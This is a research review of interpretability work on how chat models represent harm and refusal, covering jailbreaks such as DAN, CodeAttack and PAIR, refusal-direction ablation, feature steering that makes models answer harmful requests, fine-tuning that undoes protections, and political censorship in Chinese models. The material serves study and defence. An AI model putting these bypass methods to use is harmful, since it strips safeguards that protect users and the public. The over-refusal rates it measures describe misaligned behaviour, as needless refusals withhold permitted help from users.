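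Token position accounts for much of this difference. When Reblitz-Richardson read a harm direction and a refusal direction at the same instruction token of GPT-OSS, the cosine between them was 0.977 after rescaling, because the two sets of contrasting prompts overlapped heavily. Reading the directions at different tokens separated the two variables, which labeling the contrasts "harm" and "refusal" had not done. The resulting low cosine might reflect how the model stores information at each token as well as what that information is.

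*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that activations at the last template token vary along few independent dimensions, the equivalent of roughly 9 to 15 in four models. At the last content token, the three models measured had about 42 to 97. Many content directions therefore fit poorly into the space available at the template token. In OLMo-3, the projections of moral-content directions onto one another at the template token were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 used as the upper benchmark for random directions. If moral directions do not resemble one another at that token, low similarity between the harm and refusal directions there does not prove that the model ignores harm when it decides whether to refuse.

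The other problem is that a few coordinates of the residual stream can be enormous. One coordinate holds 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and one holds 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, this outlier affects the content tokens but not the last template token, so it could enter a harmfulness direction without entering a refusal direction. Suppose two directions matched perfectly in all ordinary coordinates, where each had length 1, but one of them also had a value of 10 in the outlier coordinate. Their cosine would be

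1 / √(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.10

which is about the value for Llama 2. Nothing indicates that an outlier caused the result in that model, and steering gives separate evidence that the directions differ. But the number alone can't show it. Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing directions, and checking that a well-behaved model gives the same verdict both ways.

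### Directions at reply tokens

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, followed the two variables into the model's reply. For the prompt they took both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, so that only the token differed. For the reply they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of text. With *B* for benign replies, *H* for harmful replies and *R* for refusals, their directions before scaling to unit length are

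harmfulness in the reply = H − B

refusal in the reply = R − H

Because chat models seldom give harmful replies when asked directly, the researchers obtained them by ablating the prompt's refusal direction. The second contrast compares two kinds of reply to harmful requests, which cancels out much of what the requests have in common.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine similarity between the prompt's harmfulness and refusal directions peaked around layer 12 and was lowest between layers 20 and 28. At layer 27, each prompt direction was similar to its counterpart from the reply, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly orthogonal. This is good evidence that token position doesn't fully explain the separation in Llama. If position alone had separated harmfulness from refusal in the prompt, we would have no reason to expect each direction to resemble its counterpart in the reply.

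In Qwen2.5-7B, the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt had a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network, without the strong peak seen in the middle of Llama. At layer 27, the prompt and reply directions had a cosine of 0.31 for harmfulness and 0.30 for refusal, while the harmfulness and refusal directions within the reply had a cosine of 0.69. Directions from the same tokens were thus more similar than directions for the same concept. The choice of tokens may therefore explain more of the separation in the prompt in Qwen than in Llama.

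Chua and colleagues extended the analysis to Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B. In all five model families, they found that harmfulness and refusal separated in the reply and that each direction stayed positively aligned with its counterpart in the prompt. The separation that Zhao and colleagues had described within the prompt varied more, and was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weakest in Mistral and Qwen.

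The comparison shows each model at a layer that scored highly on

(1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (the same in the reply) × |cos(harm in prompt, harm in reply)| × |cos(refusal in prompt, refusal in reply)|

This score is high exactly where the expected pattern is strong, so the replication shows that all five models have layers that come close to the pattern, but not how common such layers are. Layer 12 of Llama, where all four directions overlap heavily, would have given a different result.

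### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and a detector

If perceived harm and refusal are separate, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal signal and leave the harm signal in place. Zhao and colleagues tested this on prompts that used adversarial suffixes (strings of text optimized to defeat safety training), persuasion or prompt templates. At each of the two positions, they scored how much closer each prompt was to one reference cluster than to the other. For jailbreaks overall, the scores at the template token moved to the accepting side, but for some kinds of jailbreak, those at the instruction token stayed firmly on the harmful side.

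Chua and colleagues found three patterns among successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, which gives the model an unrestricted persona, left the harm signal high and suppressed the refusal signal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both signals. PAIR, which rewrites the request until it succeeds, lowered the harm signal below that of harmless prompts but raised the refusal signal. The model therefore complied with the PAIR prompts even though the supposed refusal direction was active, which is evidence against that activation being sufficient for refusal outside the steering experiments.

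Both reply directions were also strongly active while the model wrote harmful text in response to DAN and PAIR. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognized the harm as it wrote, and that the refusal signal came too late to change the reply. The reply's refusal direction may instead partly encode recognition of harm, because it is the difference between refusals and harmful replies, and refusals may represent the danger of a request more strongly than harmful text does. The high cosine of 0.69 in Qwen fits this explanation.

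Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This reversed the models' behavior but left the harm signal largely unchanged. They report that the refusal signal was also largely unchanged. If so, the fine-tuned models no longer turned that signal into a refusal, and a measurement at the last template token would have missed the change in behavior.

Their detector, Latent Guard, uses the clusters to decide whether a request is harmful. On persuasion prompts aimed at Qwen2, it was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. The two were roughly comparable on the other attacks. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. Like any accurate probe, it shows only that the activations still contain information about harm when refusal fails.

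Chua and colleagues tried to make models act on it. Their training method, also called HARC, adjusts a model so that harmful requests activate both directions and harmless ones activate neither. For a harmful prompt, with *p* as the cosine between the activation and each direction, the penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refusal)

and the method applies the same kind of penalty to the reply. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and a further term keeps its output on harmless requests close to the original. The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests. Attack success is the average over four jailbreaks, and the last column gives refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

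| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Average scores on general ability tests stayed about the same after training. After HARC, CodeAttack was the most successful of the four attacks in both models. Its success rate fell only from 35.0 to 29.0 percent in Llama and from 41.7 to 34.0 percent in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that CodeAttack activates neither direction in the prompt, so the training has no signal to amplify. Someone with access to the weights can also undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples.

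The results make HARC a promising defense, but they are weaker evidence about how the original model works. The penalty rewards each direction separately and does not make refusal depend on perceived harm. Ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves behavior on harmless requests, which may explain part of the difference in needless refusals. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose in the layers that HARC trained, but training created that link, so the rise does not show whether the original model relied on one.

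### From a harmful reading to a refusal

A more direct way to study the link is to make a model interpret an innocent prompt as harmful and see whether it then refuses. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing without Acting* with 100 ambiguous prompts, half of them story openings and half requests for instructions. To keep refusal out of their harm direction, they trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with the attention heads that mattered most for refusal switched off. They then added the probe's direction to the intact models and counted how often the output reflected a harmful interpretation of the prompt.

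In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful readings rose from 8 to 96 out of 100 prompts, and the model refused in about 90 of those 96. In Mistral-7B, they rose from 27 to 74, with about 69 refusals. Steered Llama-3.1-8B gave 42 harmful readings but only about four refusals. In the other 38 cases, it wrote harmful or disturbing content and added a warning. For example, a story about calm blue water turned to the smell of burning trash.

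The researchers suggest that because the prompts broke no rule, Llama had no reason to refuse. A gloomy story, for example, contains no dangerous request. But the other models received the same prompts, and Qwen must have refused about 40 of the 50 story openings even if it refused all 50 requests for instructions. The difference must therefore lie in the models or in how strongly the steering affected them. Llama produced the fewest harmful readings, and milder readings may not have been enough to cause a refusal.

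The result for Mistral and Qwen is what we would expect if perceived harm were upstream of refusal. It would also make sense if the harm direction still contained some refusal, since switching off the most important heads may leave others that contribute. Llama's result is harder to explain that way, because steering changed the meaning of the output but produced few refusals. Together with the failed reply inversion in Llama, this suggests that the effect of a harm direction depends on the model and on how researchers obtain the direction.

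### The original refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the template tokens, where the activations for misjudged requests matched the model's behavior rather than the harmfulness of the request. When Zhao and colleagues added a direction from the last of those tokens, models did not become more likely to call a request harmful, and in the bomb example the answer shifted away from calling the request harmful. The original direction therefore seems to mainly carry a signal to give a negative or declining reply, computed after the model has registered harm. Some researchers have called it a harmfulness direction, which is probably wrong for the models in which Zhao and colleagues tested it.

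The refusal direction need not be a pure refusal signal, however. The more it overlaps with the harmfulness direction at a given layer, the more harm information its ablation removes. If the cosine between the two directions is *c*, ablation leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the length of a vector along the harmfulness direction. With *c* = 0.1, as in Llama 2, 99.5 percent of the length remains, and the edited model should still be able to recognize a dangerous request. With *c* = 0.5, 87 percent would remain. Ablating a direction from around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B would therefore remove more harm information than ablating one from a late layer. Arditi and colleagues chose the layer by its effect on refusal, so the mixture of refusal and harm information in the direction may differ between their 13 models.

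Reply inversion added the refusal direction, whereas the well-known result came from removing it. Adding and removing a direction can have different effects when variables interact. To test removal in the same way, researchers could ablate the direction and then ask the edited model whether the requests it now accepts could cause harm.

The direction also seems broader than refusal in one respect and narrower in another, which is unusual for a behavior-specific feature. It can make a model answer "No" when it isn't refusing anything, yet Joad and colleagues found that removing a safety-refusal direction left many other kinds of refusal in place.

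The harmfulness direction may also be an average of directions for different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between risk categories, such as different kinds of crime, while refusal directions were more consistent. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* found that the directions for types of harm shared a structured space but did not converge on a single direction. It also found that directions from late in pretraining, before the model had learned to act as an assistant, could steer the finished chat model modestly, and that directions from later stages of training were much more effective. These findings would make sense if a model learned several representations of harm from ordinary text and safety training then connected them to a common refusal signal.

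None of these experiments raised perceived harm in an intact model while holding the refusal signal fixed, so they don't show how much of harm's effect passes through the refusal direction. Wu and colleagues came closest. They switched off a model's main refusal heads, gave it harmful prompts, and added the harm direction at increasing strength. The output became more explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at zero. This suggests that perceived harm causes refusals through those heads, though the heads may carry more than the refusal direction.

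## Harm features that drive refusal features

Testing whether perceived harm works through the refusal signal requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, using sparse autoencoder features in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies by token, so researchers can rescale some features and freeze others in the same run.

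### Searching for the features

Each layer's autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, which Yeo and colleagues narrowed down in four steps:

1. Compute a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts by difference-in-means.
2. At each layer, keep the ten features whose directions have the highest cosine with it.
3. Estimate each remaining feature's indirect effect on the first word of the reply.
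4. Keep the 20 features with the largest estimated effects.

An exact measurement would take a separate patched run for every feature. The researchers used an approximation instead:

effect ≈ gradient × (strength in the comparison run − strength in the original run)

The gradient is the rate at which the outcome changes with the feature's strength. The outcome is the probability of the comparison run's first word minus the probability of "I", which opens many refusals. The comparison run would normally use a harmless prompt, but the method needs two prompts of equal length, so Yeo and colleagues reran the harmful prompt with the refusal direction ablated.

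To check the chosen features, the researchers multiplied the features' strengths by a negative number, which reverses their contribution, and let the model write a full reply. Gemma gave harmful answers to 29 percent of harmful requests with a multiplier of −1 and 68 percent with −3, while its accuracy on a set of science questions stayed at 73 percent. Selecting features in Gemma required both the cosine and estimated-effect filters, because cosine alone failed to find features that affected refusal and estimated effect alone favored features for creativity and programming syntax.

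### Holding one set fixed

Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for each of seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the results for every category. The researchers called these the refusal features, and called the other features found for each category its harm features.

They then rescaled one set while freezing the other at its original strengths. Rescaling the shared features made the models comply more often than rescaling the category-specific ones, even on requests from the category the specific features came from. In Llama, rescaling only the category-specific features had little effect.

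With the refusal features frozen, rescaling the harm features measures only the direct effect of harm. The weak result in Llama is what we would expect if harm features act through refusal features, but irrelevant features would have given the same result. Yeo and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the refusal features could respond. They multiplied the harm features by −3 and measured

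suppression = (refusal features before − refusal features after) / refusal features before

on the template tokens after the request, where the refusal features are strongest. As a control, they rescaled random sets 100 times as large.

| Model | Features rescaled | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
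| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In Llama, the harm features changed the refusal features but had little effect on the model's behavior when the refusal features were frozen, as we would expect if the refusal features mediate the effect. In Gemma, the harm features had more effect even with the refusal features frozen, so some of their influence seems to bypass those features. That could explain why similar suppression came with a much larger drop in the probability of "I" in Gemma.

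The results don't show what fraction of the effect is mediated in either model, because one experiment counted harmful answers and the other measured the probability of a single word. That probability is also an imperfect measure of refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) steered a small Qwen model that had been giving wrong answers to factual questions. Steering could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to refuse.

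The random control is weaker than its size suggests. Multiplying an inactive feature by −3 leaves it at zero, and an autoencoder activates only a few dozen features per token. If the researchers sampled from all features, few of the random ones would have been active. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, which studied the same two models, used a fairer control for its refusal features. It ablated an equal number of randomly chosen active features, which produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

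Disguised requests make it possible to compare harm and refusal features without editing the activations. Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests phrased to sound innocent and had GPT-4o restate them openly. They kept pairs where the model answered the disguised version and refused the open one. In Llama, refusal features were 40 percent weaker for the disguised version and harm features only 10 percent weaker. In Gemma, the reductions were 73 and 49 percent. The disguise therefore seems to keep Gemma from detecting much of the harm, while in Llama it mostly weakens refusal and leaves most of the harm signal in place.

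### What the two sets represent

Yeo and colleagues sorted features by how many categories shared them. A feature for harm in general would appear in all seven categories, so they would count it as a refusal feature. One of the refusal features they list for Llama was automatically labeled "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict". The experiments are therefore better evidence that particular kinds of harm feed into a shared signal than that this signal is a decision to refuse.

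Some of the harm features appeared in several categories, with descriptions such as violence, legal terminology or consequences. The researchers suggest that the model might go from harm to legality to consequences before reaching refusal. But the descriptions are unreliable. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, people judged which kinds of harm a Llama feature concerned, and their labels matched the categories that activated it only 13 percent of the time.

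The meaning of "harm feature" also varies between papers. *REINS* (2026) uses the term for features that support writing the harmful answer, so suppressing them makes a model safer. Suppressing Yeo and colleagues' harm features, by contrast, makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusals unrelated to harm can help with the labeling problem, because a feature they share with safety refusals is unlikely to represent harm. Joad and colleagues compared eleven categories, including questions with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. For each category, they took the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts of that kind and on 32 benign ones, measured just before the reply.

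Different samples from the same category gave almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Between categories in Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarity ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Safety and content-policy refusals formed one group, and refusals over missing information or ability formed another.

Steering strongly along any of these directions made the model refuse nearly everything, so comparisons at lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 60, the direction for criminal requests made Gemma refuse every benign prompt, while the direction for incomplete questions made it refuse 47 percent. Most of this difference comes from how much steering each direction needs. At settings where Gemma refused roughly two thirds of benign prompts, six different directions all made it refuse 95 to 100 percent of harmful ones. The trade-off between refusing harmful prompts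 and refusing benign ones is therefore similar below saturation too, although the refusal rates for harmful prompts were too close to 100 percent to differ much. Kazei found a similar pattern in Qwen, where three directions 50 to 81 degrees apart each turned most wrong answers into refusal openings.

The directions differed more in the reason the model gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction from questions that treat it as a person, it cited its limits as an AI in all 25 refusals they examined. With the direction for incomplete questions, it called the request unclear in 76 percent of its refusals. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen.

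To check that topic did not cause this, Joad and colleagues rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, keeping the subject the same. Steering with a direction from the rewritten prompts raised refusals citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewrites had the intended effect but changed only four to seven replies. They also compared the steered replies with the unsteered model's, so the results don't show how much the rewriting added to the effect of the original direction.

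### A shared core

Joad and colleagues explain these results by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features are specific to certain categories. Each direction mixes the core with a few specific features. Steering along any of these directions activates the core, which makes the model refuse. The specific features affect how it words the refusal, for example by adding a legal disclaimer.

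They looked for the core in Gemma with autoencoders trained on the chat model itself. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Averaging the directions of the top ten features gave a vector that also increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 of the 16,384 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories.

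That overlap may make the shared core look larger than it is. Only a small share of features is active at any one token, so fewer than 1,000 may have distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. The rest of every list could then have been filled with features that were never active, in the same order each time. Most categories also used the same pool of benign prompts, which could also increase the overlap. Repeating the ranking with shuffled labels would show how much overlap to expect without a common refusal mechanism.

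The descriptions of the shared features don't show what they encode either. A language model described one of them as concerning harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, and as concerning unsupported media when given only requests beyond the studied model's abilities. It was given only prompts that activated the feature, so it could describe what triggers the feature but not what the feature does. A feature that encodes an upcoming refusal could well receive both descriptions.

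Joad and colleagues also cite ablation as evidence for a shared component. On a common set of refused prompts, removing a single category's direction from Gemma ended at most 14 percent of refusals. In their main results, they report that removing a direction built from all eleven categories ended 70 to 87 percent of refusals across three models, but in their detailed results they attribute those figures to directions built in other ways. There, removing the directions built from all eleven categories ended an average of about 35 percent of refusals in Qwen, 38 percent in Llama and 46 percent in Gemma.

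How well a direction worked also depended heavily on the prompts used to find it. In Gemma, a direction found with one sample of WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, ended 1.8 percent of refusals, while one found with a curated sample of the same dataset ended 75.8 percent. The failure of single-category directions is therefore weak evidence that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism.

A further comparison suggests that the usual refusal direction contains a good deal besides refusal. Joad and colleagues subtracted answered benign prompts from refused harmful ones, and separately from refused benign ones. If a common refusal signal dominated both differences, the two directions would be similar, but in Gemma-2-9B their cosine was about 0.10. Noise doesn't explain this. Repeated samples of the two contrasts gave average cosines of 0.92 and 0.77 with themselves, so a correction for noise gives

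0.10 / √(0.92 × 0.77) ≈ 0.12

Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction tracks the contrast between harmful and benign prompts more than refusal in general. This is hard to reconcile with what Zhao and colleagues found at the last template token, where wrongly refused harmless requests resembled refused harmful ones. The two groups used different models and measures, and how strongly the template tokens encode harm relative to refusal may vary between models.

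### How the choice of features limits the results

Yeo and colleagues chose features for their similarity to the refusal direction, then ranked them using a comparison run that ablated the same direction. This method was unlikely to select harm features orthogonal to that direction. It could therefore miss much of a model's representation of harm, since the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

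The selection also affects the test for mediation. The harm features had an average cosine of 0.19 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.23 for the refusal features, so reversing the harm features also subtracts some of the refusal direction. Refusal features in later layers could weaken for that reason alone, even if the model does not compute refusal from harm. Rescaling the harm features only at the words of the request would be a stricter test, because the effect would then have to pass through attention heads to reach the template tokens.

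*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps features that are active on at least five tokens, then selects the one with the strongest effect when tested. But when *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* selected features only by the number of active tokens, ablating them led to harmful answers for at most 10 percent of prompts in Gemma and 7 percent in Llama.

Another limitation is that Yeo and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base models, before chat training. These autoencoders may lack features that chat training created, possibly including a decision to refuse. For Gemma, they captured most of the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the reconstructed direction and the original was 0.86, and it rose to 0.98 after the researchers trained the autoencoders further on chat data.

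There is no single agreed set of refusal features. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* found 2,538 in Gemma and 110 in Llama, most of them described as relating to punctuation or programming. It also cites an estimate that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their features. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that amplifying refusal features lowered scores on several general benchmarks, so these features may also affect behavior other than refusal.

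The models in the two main studies have between two and nine billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion or more, which may have more backup mechanisms and separate kinds of refusal more clearly.

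## Political censorship: detecting a topic and deciding what to say

Models usually refuse the requests they represent as harmful, so perceived harm is hard to separate from the decision to refuse. Political censorship varies more across models. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and models from Chinese developers often censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, but they censor in different ways and some hardly censor at all. If several models detect the same topic but respond differently, detecting the topic can't be the same as deciding what to say about it.

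Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, treats political censorship as a natural experiment. In Frank's account, a model first detects a sensitive topic, then routes it to a policy such as refusing, and finally generates a reply. Detection would then be an upstream variable, and routing would connect it to the behavior. The table shows how human readers classified four models' replies to the same 32 sensitive questions in Chinese. A reply could belong to more than one category.

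| Model | Developer | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The language of the question mattered too. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, but in Chinese it refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, even though it clearly had the facts. Yi-1.5-9B refused nothing in English and about 6 percent of the questions in Chinese, although a probe could identify the sensitive topics from its activations. Frank considers Yi a clean case of detection without routing. However, the comparison of slanted answers did not include Yi, so it may have censored its answers without refusing.

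### Perfect probes and shuffled labels

Frank trained linear probes to separate sensitive prompts from control prompts, to test whether the models detected the sensitive topics. The probes reached 100 percent accuracy, but so did probes that separated food from technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, so the accuracy alone does not show that the models detected the topics.

A straight line can divide three points in a plane into any two groups, unless they all lie on one line. In *d* dimensions, a linear probe can reproduce any labeling of up to *d* + 1 points, with a similar exception. Frank's first set had 48 prompts, and the models' activations have about 3,000 to 4,000 dimensions. A probe could fit any labels on those prompts, so its accuracy on its training prompts was uninformative.

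In a better test, Frank trained the probe on every topic except one and tested it on the missing topic. Political probes still scored between 87.5 and 100 percent, while probes with shuffled labels fell to chance. The activations therefore contain something sensitive topics share, and the probe had not just memorized words such as "Tiananmen".

The topics may share only their connection to China. Frank's control questions keep the form of the sensitive ones but change the country. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same kind of pairs, gives two examples. A question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 becomes one about the Berlin Wall, and a question about whether Xi Jinping is a dictator becomes one about Vladimir Putin. A probe that only detected whether a question concerned China would pass the test on held-out topics.

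A fairer contrast would keep the country the same. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) built one of the training sets in *Refusal Steering* from 579 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and 562 general prompts about China. Their steering removed almost all of Qwen3-Next-80B's political refusals but preserved its refusals of harmful requests. This is good evidence that a model can have separately controllable signals for the two kinds of refusal. We can conclude less about slanted answers, because the language model that judged the replies counted state-aligned ones as refusals, so the vectors may mix slant with refusal.

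The strength of detection, measured by a probe score, also fails to predict the response. *How Alignment Routes* varied the framing of a political keyword in a small set of prompts. Qwen3-8B gave a factual answer to one prompt with a score of 8.19 but refused another with a score of 7.76, so a simple threshold on the score can't explain both responses.

### Removing the political direction

Frank ablated the political direction in four of the models to test whether they use the information the probes detect. Frank reports that GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini then answered accurately. One interpretation is that the direction triggered the models' censorship policy, and that removing it left their factual knowledge intact.

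The counts give this weaker support than the summary suggests. Human readers classified 32 replies from the multi-model panel under each condition:

| Direction ablated | Accurate | Partly accurate | Evasive | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Political | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

Ablating the political direction added two accurate replies and raised the number that were at least partly accurate from 20 to 24. Ablating the safety direction, which Frank derived from harmful and harmless requests, raised that number to 25. There was also little censorship to remove, because these three models refused between two and five of the 48 prompts in a related experiment before any edit. The replies show that the political direction did not encode the facts, since the models could still state them without it, but they are weak evidence that it encoded a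 censorship policy.

Qwen3-8B behaved very differently after the edit. It stopped refusing, but it replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and it replaced the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief opening to criticism under Mao, with the Battle of Waterloo. Of 96 replies, 39 percent described the wrong event, 20 percent gave the wrong date and 14 percent were generic filler that lost the topic. Frank counts all three as confabulation, for a total of 72 percent after rounding. Only 1 percent were accurate. Frank concludes that the direction in Qwen was entangled with factual knowledge, so the edit removed knowledge of the topic along with its sensitivity.

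The choice of control prompts offers a simple explanation. If the direction runs from other countries' history toward China's, changing it should make the model lose track of which country the question is about. The strength of the edit would make this worse. At strength α, the edit is

h' = h − α(h·r̂)r̂

which leaves (1 − α) times the original component. Ordinary ablation uses α = 1. Frank used values from 2 to 20 in Qwen, which reversed the component and, at the upper end, made it 19 times as large. An edit like that could push a representation of Tiananmen past the control events and produce Pearl Harbor.

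Frank uses the safety direction as a control, and it caused no wrong-event answers in the same model. But political prompts may have only a small component along that direction, which would make it as weak a control as a random direction.

Another experiment on Qwen3-8B suggests that the confabulation depended on the edit. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank subtracted increasing amounts of the political direction at the layer where detection forms. The model went from refusing all eight Tiananmen prompts to refusing none, and three language-model judges classified its replies as first evasive and then factual. People checked the judges only on whether a reply was a refusal, so the factual label is less certain. If the label is right, the model could still retrieve the facts after a different edit along much the same direction.

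Other work on the Qwen3 family also found that models retain the facts after censorship training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on censored topics. Across ten replies per question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking produced 26 percent of the relevant facts. It produced 73 percent after training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, which could not have taught it the missing facts.

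The edit's effect also depended on which topics were in the contrast set. Editing with a direction derived from Tiananmen prompts alone ended nearly all of Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject, but using a direction derived from eight sensitive topics lowered refusals across those topics only from 23.6 to about 18 percent. This result fits better with a direction that has a large topic-specific part than with a general censorship signal, which should have become clearer with more topics.

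### Political and safety directions

If political censorship reused the model's mechanism for refusing dangerous requests, the political and safety directions might be similar. Frank estimated the safety direction from 120 pairs of prompts and compared it with the political direction at several depths. In the Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Yi models, the cosine similarity stayed between −0.14 and 0.06. In GLM-4, it was 0.93 in the early layers, then fell to 0.51 near the middle and −0.07 toward the end.

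The GLM result depends on the prompts. When Frank estimated the political direction from a broader set of topics, the early cosine dropped from 0.93 to 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. Sample size mattered too. Yi's cosine was 0.83 when the safety direction was estimated from eight pairs, but fell to 0.06 with 120. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

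The two directions could still affect the same later components even if their cosine is low. Frank suggests this for Qwen3-8B, and writes that ablating the model's safety direction removed political censorship even though the cosine was about 0.05. The coded replies do not fit the claim that censorship was removed well. After the ablation, 35 percent were still refusals, another 23 percent evaded the question, and none was fully accurate.

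Casademunt and colleagues also tested publicly available abliterated versions of their Qwen models. They hypothesize that ablating a refusal direction makes the model represent every censored question as harmless, because the direction is derived from harmful and harmless prompts. The finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens makes this less likely, at least when the direction is taken from the template tokens. The edited model may still represent the question as forbidden but answer it anyway. Asking the model which questions are sensitive would distinguish the two possibilities.

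### Fewer refusals and more slanted answers

A model can also censor a topic by answering in the government's terms. Frank had Google's Gemini model rate the slant of replies to 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (fully aligned with the Chinese state). The averages exclude refusals.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
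| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

On parallel questions about Western countries, the models scored about 1. The refusal rate rose before it fell, and 16 questions is a small sample, so the table doesn't establish a steady trend. Gemini may also exaggerate the slant. On a different set of replies, it classified 45 percent as evading in the government's favor, while a human reader classified 16 percent that way.

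A larger study found the same shift in models that interpret images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 replies from nine models. Across four Qwen generations, refusals fell as state-aligned descriptions increased. Two language models judged every reply, and on a sample of 200, their labels matched the majority of three human experts about 89 percent of the time. The generations differed in size, and the newest had a different architecture, so changes in censorship training may not explain the whole shift.

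Editing the weights separates refusal from slant more directly. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a version whose refusal direction had been removed. The edit ended every refusal to discuss 1989. It also raised the model's scores by 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from −1 (the Chinese government's positions) to +1 (the opposing positions). But the edited model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China when asked in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese. The edit should have removed much more of the slant if the refusal direction carried the model's detection of forbidden topics and the slant depended on that detection.

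Slant may not require a learned censorship policy. Ko also tested Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA. Bolt affirmed the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91 when it was written in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, but 0.06 when it was written in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan. Ko also found that the Chinese government's terms for Taiwan appeared 3.7 times as often on web pages in Simplified characters as on pages in Traditional characters. A model could learn that association from ordinary text, without a stage that detects a sensitive topic and then selects a policy.

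Frank attributes the differences between models mainly to training after the initial stage on general text. GLM-4's accurate answers in Chinese support this to some extent, because they show that answering in Chinese doesn't always produce slant. But developers may also use different texts in the initial stage, and comparing the models' behavior can't separate the effect of those texts from the effect of later training.

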